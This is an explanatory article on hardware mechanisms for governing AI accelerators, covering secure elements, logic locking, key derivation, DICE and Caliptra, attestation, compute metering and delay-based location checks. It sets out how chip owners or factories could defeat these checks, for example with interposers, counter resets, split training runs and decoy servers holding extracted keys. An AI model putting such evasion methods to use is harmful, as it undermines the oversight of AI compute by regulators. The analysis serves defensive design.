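The encryption in the first two steps keeps the firmware confidential, but a factory could still replace the microcontroller with one it had loaded with malicious firmware elsewhere. The signed statement guards against this swap. Graphcore would put a fresh secret into the bootloader for each batch of microcontrollers, derive a signing key pair from it, and keep only the public key, with a certificate that contains the batch number and expires on the production date. A substitute without the batch secret can't sign the statement, and the nonce stops the factory from reusing a statement from a genuine board.

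All microcontrollers in a batch share this secret, which limits the protection. An attacker could extract it from one of them, or steal the firmware key from the hardware security module and decrypt the bootloader. Substitutes would then pass the check for the rest of that batch. The signed statement also needs to include the public keys from the signing requests. Otherwise a dishonest tester could send Graphcore a genuine statement from one board along with signing requests for the tester's own key pairs.

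Graphcore had the chip manufactured on a 7 nm process, and the researchers tested it on a development board. They describe the factory procedure as an example of what a production version would use, and report no trial of it in a factory. Because Graphcore keeps no copies of device secrets, it can't work out a chip's new keys when a firmware update changes them after delivery. It would have to collect new signing requests from customers' data centres and check that they came from real chips. To avoid this, each board has one identity key that stays the same through updates and can be used to certify the new keys.

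### Adding randomness after delivery

Caliptra lets a buyer protect a chip whose device secret may have been stolen before delivery. The chip arrives with 256 bits of blank fuses, called "field entropy", and the buyer instructs it to program random bits into them. At the next restart, the chip combines these bits with its device secret to create a second identity, which the buyer records and relies on from then on. A thief who has only the device secret can imitate the original identity but not the new one.

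The buyer is vulnerable while recording the new identity. The chip uses its original identity to authenticate the new one, and the thief can imitate the original, so the thief could try to register a false identity over the network. CHIPS Alliance tells buyers to design their procedure to prevent this. A technician could, for instance, connect to the chip directly before it joins any network. Field entropy also gives no protection if someone copies the fuses after the buyer has programmed them, for example during a repair. Each fuse can be programmed only once, so a second-hand buyer may find none left.

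CHIPS Alliance designed field entropy for owners who want to protect their chips, but in AI governance the owner may be the attacker. A company could bribe a factory worker for the device secrets, buy the chips and choose the field entropy itself. It would then know both random values, so the second identity would add little protection. A regulator would want the field entropy to come from the chip's own random number generator or from an inspector, before the owner takes possession. It would also want all the spare fuses filled, because an owner who programmed some of them later would change the chip's second identity. The chip would then have to be registered again, which would give the owner another chance to substitute a false identity.

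OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, has a feature that may suit a regulator better. When the chip changes hands, it mixes its factory key with another secret, according to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*. The company that created the chip loads this secret, so the new owner doesn't need to know it.

### Activating chips one at a time

None of these measures stops a foundry from making extra chips, which would have no certificates but could still train AI models. In 2008, Roy and colleagues proposed EPIC ("Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits"), a scheme in which a new chip doesn't work properly until its designer activates it.

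EPIC relies on logic locking. The designer inserts extra gates into the circuit, each controlled by one bit of a key. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The designer can add an XOR gate to a plain wire and assign it the key bit 0, or replace an inverter with an XOR gate and assign it the key bit 1. With the right key, the circuit computes what the designer intended. If a bit is wrong, its gate inverts a signal that should pass unchanged or passes one that should be inverted, and the circuit usually gives wrong results.

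All the chips come from the same masks, so the same key unlocks all of them. To control how many chips work, EPIC delivers this common key to each chip separately. When a new chip first receives power, it generates its own RSA key pair. The foundry reads out the public key and sends it to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the common key. The foundry enters the encrypted key into the chip, which decrypts it and unlocks the circuit. That encrypted key is useless for any other chip, so the designer can count and limit activations.

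El Massad and colleagues argue that this protection disappears if the common key leaks. The foundry can then change the masks to wire the correct key into the circuit, and every chip made with them works without activation, however well it protects its own private key.

They also found that an attacker can recover much of the common key from the locked design. Chip designers use software that turns a description of a function into an efficient arrangement of gates. EPIC adds its locking gates after this step. An attacker can guess a key, work out what function the circuit would then compute, and run the design software on that function. If the guess is right, the result should resemble the locked circuit without its extra gates. The researchers changed one key bit at a time and kept the changes that improved the match. On one circuit designed with commercial software, they recovered an average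 of 24.5 bits of a 32-bit key, where random guessing would get 16. Their best result for a 64-bit key was 59 correct bits. An attacker with that result would not know which five bits were wrong, but could find the key by trying at most 8.3 million combinations, given some way to recognise the right one.

Earlier attacks recovered whole keys of up to 128 bits by comparing the locked design with the inputs and outputs of an activated chip. El Massad and colleagues also cite an attack by Maes and colleagues on the messages between foundry and designer. If the designer can't tell whether a public key comes from a real chip, a foundry could send its own public key and decrypt the common key from the reply.

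As a defence, El Massad and colleagues developed Meerkat, which adds the lock while the software is arranging the gates. They proved that the locked design reveals nothing about the key. But Meerkat becomes impractically large for some functions, including multiplication, and multipliers perform most of the computation in an AI accelerator. A designer could lock other parts of the chip instead, but locking just the instruction decoder of a small processor made its core 37 per cent larger. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who has a working chip, as the buyer of an accelerator does.

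### Fitting a secure element to an existing accelerator

Manufacturers are producing many accelerators without governance features, so O'Gara and colleagues consider methods that could be added to existing chips especially valuable. A secure element for such an accelerator would have to be a separate part, for example on the circuit board, with its own secret and certificate.

The connection between the two parts is then exposed. An attacker can insert an interposer, a small circuit that reads, blocks or changes the signals between two components. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can use one to bypass checks made by a separate root of trust. Graphcore's prototype has a similar weakness, because its microcontroller communicates with the accelerator through a second controller over unprotected links. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that a physical attacker could read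 the encryption keys passing to the accelerator, or falsify the microcontroller's record of what firmware the second controller runs. They propose moving the microcontroller's functions onto the accelerator die, which is possible only for new chips.

For existing chips, O'Gara and colleagues suggest component pairing, in which parts check each other's identifiers and refuse to work with parts they weren't paired with. An attacker could copy a plain serial number, so each part should instead prove that it holds a private key. At installation, the secure element would store the accelerator's public key, and the accelerator would store the element's. At every start, each would send the other a nonce and check the signed reply. They would also need to agree on a fresh key to protect all later messages. Otherwise an interposer could let the signed replies through and then alter commands.

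This kind of pairing requires an accelerator that already has a private key and can run new firmware. If a GPU has no key, the secure element might instead check a fingerprint based on timing, like the one Tee and Happel developed, but nobody appears to have tested one for this purpose.

The manufacturer could stop an owner from removing the element by releasing firmware that starts only after the paired element replies, provided that the accelerator also refuses to load older versions. Graphcore's board has a simpler dependency, in which the reset signals of the microcontroller, the second controller and the accelerator are wired together so that software can't restart one while the others keep running. An owner with the right tools could cut or bypass that wiring unless an enclosure protected it.

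Soldering the element to the circuit board wouldn't bind it to the accelerator, because an owner can move the accelerator to another board. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. An owner with access to such a line could move an accelerator to a board without the element, and only a check inside the accelerator would then stop it from working.

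Many of the accelerators are already in their owners' data centres, where an owner could connect the element to a different accelerator during enrolment. An inspector would therefore have to watch the installation or carry it out elsewhere. The inspector would also need sales records or another independent count of the owner's chips to find any the owner had hidden.

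## Deriving working keys with one-way functions

A secure element needs keys to sign reports, to encrypt data that it keeps outside the chip, and possibly to check tags on operating licences. It could use the device secret for all of these tasks, but then one task could undermine another. Suppose a chip uses a single symmetric key to tag reports and to check tags on licences. An owner who can influence the wording of a report, such as by naming a training job, might get the chip to tag a string that also parses as a licence. The chip would later accept that licence, even though the issuer never made it.

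There are other reasons not to use the device secret directly. Nobody can replace a secret stored in fuses, and every use gives an attacker with measuring equipment another chance to learn it. Algorithms also need keys in different forms. An elliptic-curve private key must be a number within a certain range, while an encryption key is usually a string of 128 or 256 bits. Chips therefore compute separate working keys from the secret and use those instead.

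### Key derivation functions

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that turns a secret into a new key:

K = KDF(S, label, context)

Here S is the device secret. Chen (2022), in *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the label as a string that identifies the key's purpose. The context holds related information, such as the identities of the parties that will use the key. A chip with the serial number 4711 could compute:

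- K_identity = KDF(S, "identity", 4711), from which it makes its signing key pair
- K_storage = KDF(S, "storage", 4711), with which it encrypts data on an external flash chip
- K_licence = KDF(S, "licence", 4711), with which it checks the tags on licences

The same inputs always give the same key, so the chip can lose its working keys when the power goes off and recompute them at the next start. A manufacturer that injected S and kept a copy can also compute K_licence and give it to the issuer. The issuer can then tag licences for this chip without learning S or the other two keys.

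An attacker who steals K_licence can't work back to S, because the function is one-way. But that property alone doesn't protect the other keys. If a device derived its keys as K = H(S) ⊕ label, hashing the secret and XORing the result with the label, the attacker still couldn't get S. They could, however, XOR K_licence with "licence" to get H(S), then XOR that with "storage" to get K_storage. Chen's standard therefore builds on pseudorandom functions. Without the secret, nobody can feasibly tell the outputs of such a function from random values, so K_licence gives no usable information about K_storage.

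Another simple design is H(S ‖ label), where ‖ joins two strings end to end. This design is flawed if H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which reads its input block by block and outputs its complete internal state after the last block. Someone who has one derived key can continue hashing from that state and compute the key for certain longer labels that begin with the same text, without knowing S. HMAC, one of three pseudorandom functions that Chen approves, prevents this by hashing the message with the key, then hashing the result with the key.

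One call of HMAC with SHA-256 gives 256 bits. For a longer key, the chip makes several calls and numbers them with a counter, i. The code in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* gives the input to each call:

i ‖ label ‖ 0x00 ‖ context ‖ L

The zero byte, 0x00, separates the label from the context. Without it, the label "ab" with the context "c" would give the same key as the label "a" with the context "bc". L is the length of the whole key in bits. Because L is part of the input, a 128-bit key and a 256-bit key with the same label are unrelated. Otherwise the shorter key would be the first half of the longer one.

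Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, used a one-way function on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for running AI outside data centres. They wanted to stop someone with full control of the operating system from stealing the AI model on the device. In their design, the model's distributor burns a secret into the device's fuses and derives an encryption key from it with the label "ekb" and the context "encryption". The distributor encrypts the model with this key, and the device derives the same key inside its trusted execution environment. Since the fuses hold only a secret for deriving keys, the distributor can change the encryption algorithm later without new fuses.

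The Jetson's cryptographic hardware supports only CMAC, another of the approved functions. Chen warns that someone who knows the secret and can choose enough of the input may be able to force a CMAC-derived key to a value picked in advance. A dishonest manufacturer might use this to give several chips the same key. Vandenberghe and colleagues fixed the label and the context in their code, so an attacker has no input left to choose.

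Different labels produce different keys, but they do not stop hostile firmware from requesting a key it should not have. NVIDIA's key derivation function for Jetson devices takes the label and the context from the calling program. If an accelerator worked the same way and its owner managed to run altered firmware, that firmware could pass in the label "licence" and receive the real licence key.

### Tying keys to the firmware

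The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) addresses this problem by including the firmware in the calculation. The scheme comes from an industry standards body, and the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines its first stage. The standard's name for the device secret is the unique device secret (UDS), and the value that the chip derives from it is the compound device identifier (CDI). At each start:

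1. The chip resets, and the hardware allows the first boot code to read the UDS.
2. The boot code hashes the next piece of code that the chip will run. It can also include settings that affect how that code runs.
3. The boot code computes CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(next code)).
4. It tells the hardware to block access to the UDS until the next reset, and erases any copies from memory.
5. It starts the next code and passes it the CDI.

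Each later stage can repeat the procedure, using the value it received in place of the UDS. The standard also permits a plain hash, H(UDS ‖ H(next code)), but notes that HMAC protects the UDS better. When debugging is enabled, the hardware must either block access to the UDS or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros, so an engineer using a debug port can't make the chip compute its normal keys.

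In this example, a chip has the secret S, its loader has the hash h1, and its main firmware has the hash h2. The boot code computes a = HMAC(S, h1), hides S and starts the loader. The loader computes b = HMAC(a, h2), erases a and starts the main firmware, which derives its signing key from b.

| Code on the chip | Value the loader receives | Value the main firmware receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loader, approved firmware | a = HMAC(S, h1) | b = HMAC(a, h2) |
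| Approved loader, altered firmware | a | b′ = HMAC(a, h2′) |
| Altered loader, approved firmware | a′ = HMAC(S, h1′) | b″ = HMAC(a′, h2) |

An owner who changes one bit of the main firmware changes its hash, so the firmware receives b′ and signs with a different key. A regulator who expects the key derived from b will reject the signature. The owner might instead write a replacement loader that starts the altered firmware but uses h2, the hash of the approved version. This also fails, because the boot code hashes the replacement loader and gives it a′ instead of a. The loader can compute HMAC(a′, h2), but it needs a to obtain b.

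DICE hashes code before it runs, so the keys stay the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the main firmware, and the attacker may then learn the main firmware's secret. When the manufacturer fixes the flaw, the firmware's hash changes and the chip derives a new secret, which the attacker can't compute without the loader's secret. A flaw in the loader does more damage, because an attacker who learns the loader's secret can compute the right secret for any main firmware, including future versions, until the manufacturer changes the loader too.

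No earlier stage hashes the boot code itself. On simple chips this code is permanent, but the Trusted Computing Group also allows boot code that the manufacturer can update through a secure process. Such an update does not normally change the CDI, so no one could detect it from the chip's keys. A regulator who distrusts the manufacturer therefore has reason to prefer permanent boot code.

### Turning derived values into key pairs

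Caliptra, the open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, uses derived values to create signing key pairs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for its permanent startup code, gives the exact labels. The chip creates its factory identity as follows:

1. It computes a first value, KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi"), and erases the UDS.
2. It derives a seed from the first value with the label "idevid_ecc_key". It generates an elliptic-curve key pair from this seed and erases the seed.
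3. It derives another seed from the first value with the label "idevid_mldsa_key". This one produces a key pair for ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers.

Generating a key pair normally requires fresh random numbers. Here the chip uses the seed instead, so it gets the same key pair every time it starts and does not have to store it. For the elliptic curve, the seed determines the private key d and therefore the public key Q. For ML-DSA, the chip keeps only a 32-byte seed and recreates the much larger private key whenever it signs.

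A large quantum computer could compute d from Q and forge the chip's elliptic-curve signatures. Recovering the device secret from d would still be infeasible, because the best known quantum search only halves the effective length of a secret, in this case from 512 bits to 256. ML-DSA avoids the elliptic-curve weakness, but its public keys take 2,592 bytes and its signatures 4,627, compared with 96 bytes each for the elliptic-curve versions. Caliptra signs with both algorithms, but a verifier is protected against quantum computers only if it checks the ML-DSA signature.

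The factory identity is the first of four layers. For the second, the chip mixes in field entropy, random bits that the buyer can add after delivery. The third depends on the first piece of updatable firmware, its version number, the public keys used to check its signatures, and whether debugging is on. That firmware then repeats the step to create the fourth layer for the main firmware. At each layer, the chip uses the current private key to sign a certificate for the next public key, then withholds that private key from later code. The certificates for the firmware layers include the firmware hashes, so a verifier can compare them with a list of approved versions. Caliptra starts up and produces this chain in less than 200 milliseconds, according to CHIPS Alliance.

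### Keeping an identity through updates

Because DICE ties keys to firmware, a chip gets a new key when an honest owner installs a security patch. The verifier then needs evidence that the new key belongs to the same chip. The Trusted Computing Group leaves this to the manufacturer.

Caliptra's first two layers do not depend on updatable firmware, so after an update the chip derives the same second-layer key as before and uses it to certify the new firmware key. A regulator who has registered the second-layer public key can check this certificate remotely and see which firmware the chip has loaded.

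Vaswani and colleagues derive two values from the UDS. The first depends on the UDS alone and yields Graphcore's permanent key, the card identity key. The second also depends on the hash of the secondary bootloader, an updatable program, so the platform identity key it yields changes with each bootloader update. Graphcore would also issue a certificate that lists the hashes of the old and new firmware.

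The permanent identity is more exposed in this design than in Caliptra. The primary bootloader passes the permanent value to the secondary bootloader, which uses it to create the card identity key. An attacker who exploited a flaw in any version of the secondary bootloader might learn this value and could then certify false platform keys indefinitely. In Caliptra, only the permanent startup code handles the private keys of the first two layers, and it erases them before any updatable firmware runs. Vaswani and colleagues mention a hardened variant of their scheme.

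### Ladders of firmware versions

Encrypted storage is harder to reconcile with firmware updates. If the storage key depends on the firmware's hash, every update makes the stored data unreadable. If the key never changes, an owner can reinstall an old version, which still carries the manufacturer's valid signature, and exploit a known flaw in it to reach the data.

Caliptra's solution is a ladder of keys. The manufacturer gives each release of the firmware a security version number, v, and raises the number after fixing a serious vulnerability. If N is the highest number that the design allows, the startup code computes

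K(N) = KDF(C, "si_init", state)

K(v) = KDF(K(v + 1), "si_extend")

The chip also derives its second-layer identity from C. The state records the chip's stage, such as manufacturing or production, and whether its debug ports are locked. A chip with unlocked debug ports therefore gets a different key ladder.

Suppose N is 10 and the chip loads firmware version 7. The startup code applies the one-way function three times to K(10) and gives the firmware the result, K(7). To read data that version 5 stored, version 7 applies the function twice more and gets K(5). Version 5 can't read data that version 6 or 7 stored, because it has only K(5) and would have to invert the function to find K(6) or K(7).

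Because Caliptra can replace its main firmware without a full restart, its startup code records the lowest version that has run since the last full restart and supplies only that version's key. If an operator updates from version 5 to version 7 this way, version 7 receives K(5). The chip overwrote C and the higher keys during startup, so it can't compute K(7) until it fully restarts.

Fuses can also record the oldest version that Caliptra will accept. The ladder still helps if nobody has updated those fuses or if an attacker bypasses the check. For example, an accelerator might use ladder keys to protect a log of its computing time. An owner who went back from version 7 to version 5 could not read or forge entries encrypted under K(7), but entries written under version 5 would remain exposed. The owner could also replace the whole log with an older genuine copy. To detect that, the chip would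 need a counter that nobody can turn back.

### One master key or 100,000 separate secrets

Key derivation can also supply the device secrets themselves. Instead of choosing a random secret for each chip, a manufacturer can keep one master key and compute

K_i = KDF(K_master, ID_i),

where ID_i is the serial number of chip i. Chen describes the general arrangement, in which one party derives keys from a secret that only it knows and distributes them to others.

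For a fleet of 100,000 chips, deriving each chip's key from K_master replaces a table of 100,000 secrets with a single key. The issuer no longer has to keep a growing table backed up and consistent across several sites, which matters more than the 3.2 megabytes of storage saved (at 32 bytes per secret). It can put K_master in a hardware security module, which recomputes a chip's key whenever the issuer needs to make a tag for that chip.

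An attacker who opens chip 4711 learns K_4711 but can't compute K_master or any other chip's key. In this respect the method is as safe as independent secrets. But an attacker who gets K_master can compute all 100,000 keys, because the serial numbers are not secret. At a million derivations per second, this would take a tenth of a second.

| How chips get their secrets | What the issuer keeps | What a thief gains by copying it |
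|---|---|---|
| Each chip draws its own and releases a public key | 100,000 public keys | No chip's private key |
| The manufacturer injects random secrets, and the issuer keeps copies | 100,000 secrets | The secrets of all chips in the table |
| The manufacturer derives them from a master key | One master key | The secrets of all chips, including future ones |

Independent secrets are therefore much safer than a master key only if nobody collects them. A stolen table of secrets exposes as many existing chips as a stolen master key, though it doesn't expose chips made later. If each chip generates its own secret and nobody keeps a copy, an attacker who wants all 100,000 secrets has to attack the chips themselves.

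A manufacturer can limit the damage from a stolen key by adding batch keys between the master key and the chip secrets. It might divide the fleet into 100 batches of 1,000 chips, compute K_batch = KDF(K_master, batch number) for each batch, and derive each chip's secret from its batch key. Factories would receive only the batch keys they needed, so a thief who stole one could compute only that batch's 1,000 secrets. The master key would stay in one guarded place, but anyone who stole it could still compute every secret in the fleet.

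The Trusted Computing Group requires device secrets to be uncorrelated. Secrets derived from a master key look uncorrelated to anyone who does not hold that key. A regulator who examined the public keys of all 100,000 chips could not tell whether the manufacturer had used a master key, and would have to inspect the provisioning process to find out.

### Weak and stolen secrets

A KDF can turn a short or predictable secret into a long key that looks random, but the key is no harder to guess than the secret. The Trusted Computing Group states that no derived key can have greater security strength than the UDS. If a faulty generator can produce only 2^32 different secrets, an attacker making a million guesses per second could try them all in about 72 minutes, even if the derived keys are 512 bits long. Similarly, a 256-bit key hashed from a PUF pattern with 82 bits of uncertainty has only 82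 bits of uncertainty.

*Extract-and-Expand HKDF* (Krawczyk and Eronen, 2010) recommends adding a salt, a random value that need not be secret, when deriving keys from a source that is not uniformly random. Using a different salt for each chip would also prevent an attacker from preparing one table of secrets and public keys for the whole fleet. Searching separately for the secrets of 100,000 chips would take up to 13.6 years on the same equipment, though searching for one chip's secret would still take only 72 minutes.

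Derivation offers no protection once an attacker has read the device secret. Caliptra's labels are public, and anyone with a copy of the approved firmware can hash it. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker with that secret can create a complete false set of identities and firmware keys for the chip. An owner could then run altered firmware on the accelerator and use a laptop to sign reports with the approved version's key. A firmware update would not help, because the owner could hash the new version and derive its key too. Field entropy would not help either, since an owner who can read one set of fuses can probably read the other.

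## Signed reports of identity, location and use

A chip that has derived a signing key and holds a certificate for it can send signed reports about itself, a practice known as attestation. A report might cover the chip's identity, its firmware, the amount of computing it has done or its location. The signature protects all of these against later changes, but the chip can measure some of them much better than others. It can hash its own firmware, for example, but has no direct way to determine which country it is in.

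### One report, from request to verdict

Suppose a regulator (the verifier) wants to know whether accelerator 4711 still runs approved firmware. All messages between the regulator and the chip pass through a server that the chip's owner controls.

1. The verifier picks a random nonce and sends it to the chip, so that the owner can't answer with an old report.
2. The chip collects its measurements. These include the hashes of its firmware, which it computed while starting up, and settings such as whether its debug ports are locked.
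3. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together. It sends back the measurements, the signature and its certificates.
4. The verifier checks the certificates one by one, from the chip's signing key up to the manufacturer's key, which it already knows.
5. It looks for these certificates on a revocation list. The manufacturer uses this list to withdraw certificates, for instance after learning that someone has extracted a chip's key.
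6. It checks the signature with the chip's public key and confirms that the report contains the right nonce.
7. It compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the manufacturer has published for approved firmware.

A verifier that ignores the revocation list will accept reports signed with a key known to be stolen. Its reference values also have to be current, or it will reject reports from honest owners who have just installed a security patch.

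NVIDIA uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for operators of its data-centre GPUs. As NVIDIA describes it, the customer installs an agent, a small program on each server, which requests measurements from the GPU. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to NVIDIA. The agent sends the signed measurements to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with Reference Integrity Manifests, files of expected values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the GPU's startup firmware. The attestation service returns a pass or fail. It runs the check daily, and customers can request extra checks.

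NVIDIA's description leaves out nonces and revocation lists, so a regulator would have to ask about both. A regulator who saw only the verdict would also rely on NVIDIA's server. To check the chip's signature independently, the regulator would need the signed measurements and the manifests.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs, including the H100 and H200, but attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. As NVIDIA describes the service, an operator who enrols an H100 therefore gets monitoring without signed evidence of which chip is reporting. Hopper chips do have signing keys, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) mentions a successful demonstration on H100s of a location check that relies on the chip's ability to authenticate itself.

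### A valid signature on a false number

If an owner resets an accelerator's operation counter to zero every night, the secure element will sign a count that is too low. The report will still pass verification, because the certificate is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the signature matches.

The firmware measurement can reveal only some ways of falsifying a usage report. If the owner installed altered firmware to reset the counter, the hash will differ from the reference value. If the owner exploited a flaw in approved firmware after startup, the hash will still match, because the chip computed it before the attack. It will also match if the owner tampered with a sensor on the circuit board, such as a power meter, because the firmware is unchanged. A regulator who wants to trust the reported number therefore needs the meter, its wires and the code that reads it to be as well protected as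 the key.

In Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA describes signatures only for the integrity measurements. Readings such as utilisation, temperature and power draw reach NVIDIA through the agent, which is open source and runs on the customer's own server, so a customer could rewrite it to send false readings. This is a serious problem if a government wants to use the readings to check on the operator, but hardly matters for the service's original purpose, since an operator looking for faulty GPUs has no reason to deceive itself.

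### Counting operations

Accelerators already contain many of the counters that a usage report would need. Ansari, drawing on RAND's work, lists counters on the H100 for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption, and traffic over the links to other GPUs (NVLink) and to the rest of the server (PCIe).

Several counters can be partly checked against one another. A chip that reported heavy traffic with other GPUs but almost no arithmetic would deserve a closer look. The readings can also indicate what kind of work a cluster is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an owner who disguises training.

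A usage counter must never go backwards, even if the owner cuts the power or restores an old copy of the external flash. The chip therefore needs a small piece of permanent memory that it can change in only one direction, such as a set of fuses.

One possible design uses a row of fuses on the die and a record in external flash. Let D be the maximum number of operations the chip can perform in a day. For a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, D is 8.64 × 10^19.

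1. Before it starts any work, the chip blows one fuse. This entitles it to do an amount of work D, after which it must blow another.
2. At an orderly shutdown, the chip saves its exact total, c, and the number of fuses blown so far, n. It adds a tag made with a key derived from its device secret, then does no more work until it restarts.
3. At the next start, the chip checks the tag and counts the fuses that are now blown, m. It computes its total as c + D × (m − n).

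After an orderly shutdown, m equals n and the total is exact. Otherwise, the total can be too high but never too low. After a power cut, the chip has no record of its latest work, so it adds a full day to the total. Restoring an old record doesn't help the owner, because the chip then adds a full day for every fuse blown since that record.

However, the design uses up fuses. An array of 4,096 would last 11 years at one fuse a day, but a chip that restarted every hour would exhaust it in less than six months. A separate secure element with flash on its own die would avoid this problem.

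### From many chips to one training run

Rules such as the EU's apply to the total computation behind a model, so someone has to combine the reports from individual chips. In the simplest scheme, each chip signs its counter reading when a training run begins and again when it ends, and includes a number that identifies the run. The verifier subtracts each chip's first reading from its second and adds up the differences.

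Take 10,000 accelerators, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Together they perform

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

operations, about three times the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the owner submitted reports from only 3,000 of them, the total would be 9.3 × 10^24 and the run would appear to fall below the threshold. Every one of those 3,000 reports would be correct.

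An independent list of the owner's chips would expose the missing 7,000. Electricity use gives a rougher check. If each accelerator draws 700 watts, 10,000 of them use 168,000 kilowatt-hours a day, while 3,000 would use about 50,000. The owner could answer that the other chips were running climate simulations. An inspector couldn't disprove that from power readings alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often an inspector using them would mistake other work for training.

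The owner could also report every chip but register one run as separate runs. It might stop after 25 days, when the total is 8.6 × 10^24, save the model and register the rest as a new run. The chips could sign a hash of the model's weights at the start and end of each run, so that the verifier could see when one run continues another. But the owner could prevent the hashes from matching by changing a single weight between runs.

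Petrie and Aarne try to deal with this by observing the data itself. In their flexHEG design, the secure processor beside each accelerator can check workloads without trusting the accelerator's internal operation. These processors would exchange authenticated messages and could keep a joint account of work spread over many chips, but they would have to avoid counting any work twice. If two chips each do 5 units of work and then exchange results, they share a history of 10 units. If they exchange results again and add their totals, they get 20, although only 10 units of work were done. Each processor must therefore track which contributions its total already includes.

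Ansari considers on-chip metering technically plausible but in need of research, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. For now, regulators who want usage figures would mostly depend on cloud companies' billing records. These already list the chips and hours each customer has used, but they don't cover companies that use their own hardware.

### Location from response delay

A chip can't rely on GPS to find its location, because the signals often fail to penetrate data centre walls and an attacker can imitate them. Network addresses are also unreliable. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 NVIDIA B300 GPUs through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. The addresses appeared to be in China, where sales of the B300 face strict US controls, but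 Lava cautioned that a proxy could have routed the traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared several methods in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) and found the most promise in measuring response delays. The method needs landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock. Since the message had to travel to the chip and back, the distance d can be no greater than

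d = v × t / 2,

where t is the measured delay and v is the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so a delay of 10 milliseconds (ms) puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km.

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight, and routers and the chip add delay. If the chip takes at least 2 ms to sign, the verifier could subtract that time and lower the limit to 800 km. Subtracting it is safe only if the owner can't make the chip sign faster. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, whose signals travel at almost 300,000 km per second. This raises the limit for the full 10 ms delay to 1,500 km.

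A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre, or 17 ms over an ideal radio link. If a chip answers in 5 ms, the verifier can rule out Shenzhen by a wide margin. The margin shrinks near a border. To show that a data centre is on the right side of a border 150 km away, a single landmark beside the data centre would have to receive the reply in under 1.5 ms. Landmarks in several places help, because the chip must lie within the permitted distance of each.

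Response delays can show that a chip is close to a landmark, but not that it is far away. Network congestion, or an owner who deliberately delays replies, enlarges the area where the chip could be. A chip that answers in 60 ms might be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore behind a slow connection. The regulator then has to decide how to treat an owner whose result is inconclusive, and how many honest owners it is willing to subject to follow-up inspections.

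The method seems inexpensive. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than a million dollars and that the method would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The demonstration on H100s used servers that Google rents out, so new landmarks may not always be necessary. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, delay measurements can identify the country a chip is in without hardware changes.

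### Relays and decoys

Suppose a company registers an accelerator in Singapore, ships it to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary server at the registered address. When the landmark's nonce arrives, the server can't sign it because the key is inside the accelerator, so it has to relay the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The relay makes the network address look right, but the reply still takes at least 26 ms over fibre. The company can't prepare replies in advance because it doesn't know the nonce.

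If the company has extracted the accelerator's key, it can put a copy on the server in Singapore, which then signs the nonce and replies within a millisecond. The landmark receives a fresh nonce, a valid signature and an unrevoked certificate, while the accelerator trains models in Shenzhen and never contacts a landmark. Longer observation won't expose the decoy, because its replies are the same as those of a chip that is really in Singapore. An inspector would have to visit the site, or the verifier would have to test the hardware itself, for example with Tee and Happel's timing fingerprints. Delay-based location is therefore only as secure as the key, and it is threatened by attacks such as TEE.fail, which recovered keys by tapping a server's memory connections.

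When the secure element is a separate part, the company may not need to extract the key. It could remove the element, leave it in Singapore and ship only the accelerator. The landmark would still correctly locate the element, but the accelerator would be elsewhere. Pairing the two parts would prevent this only if the accelerator needed frequent, fast replies from its element to keep running.

Researchers have begun to test a way of verifying location that doesn't depend on a stored key. A team led by Krister Shalm tested it at the Colorado campus of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Portfolio's *Kijátszhatatlan, kvantumtechnológián alapuló biztonsági rendszert teszteltek az Egyesült Államokban* (2026). The party to be located was between two stations 195 metres apart. One station created a pair of entangled photons, kept one and sent the other to the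 party. Both stations also sent random numbers, timed to arrive together at the claimed position. The party had to use these numbers to work out how to measure the photon, then return the result at once. A photon's quantum state can't be copied without disturbing it, so accomplices elsewhere can't each work on a copy.

Scott Glancy, a NIST physicist who worked on the experiment, expects everyday use to be more than a decade away, because it needs large and reliable networks for distributing entangled photons. The test would show only that some device at that position had measured the photon, so a regulator would still need a way to tell that the device was accelerator 4711.

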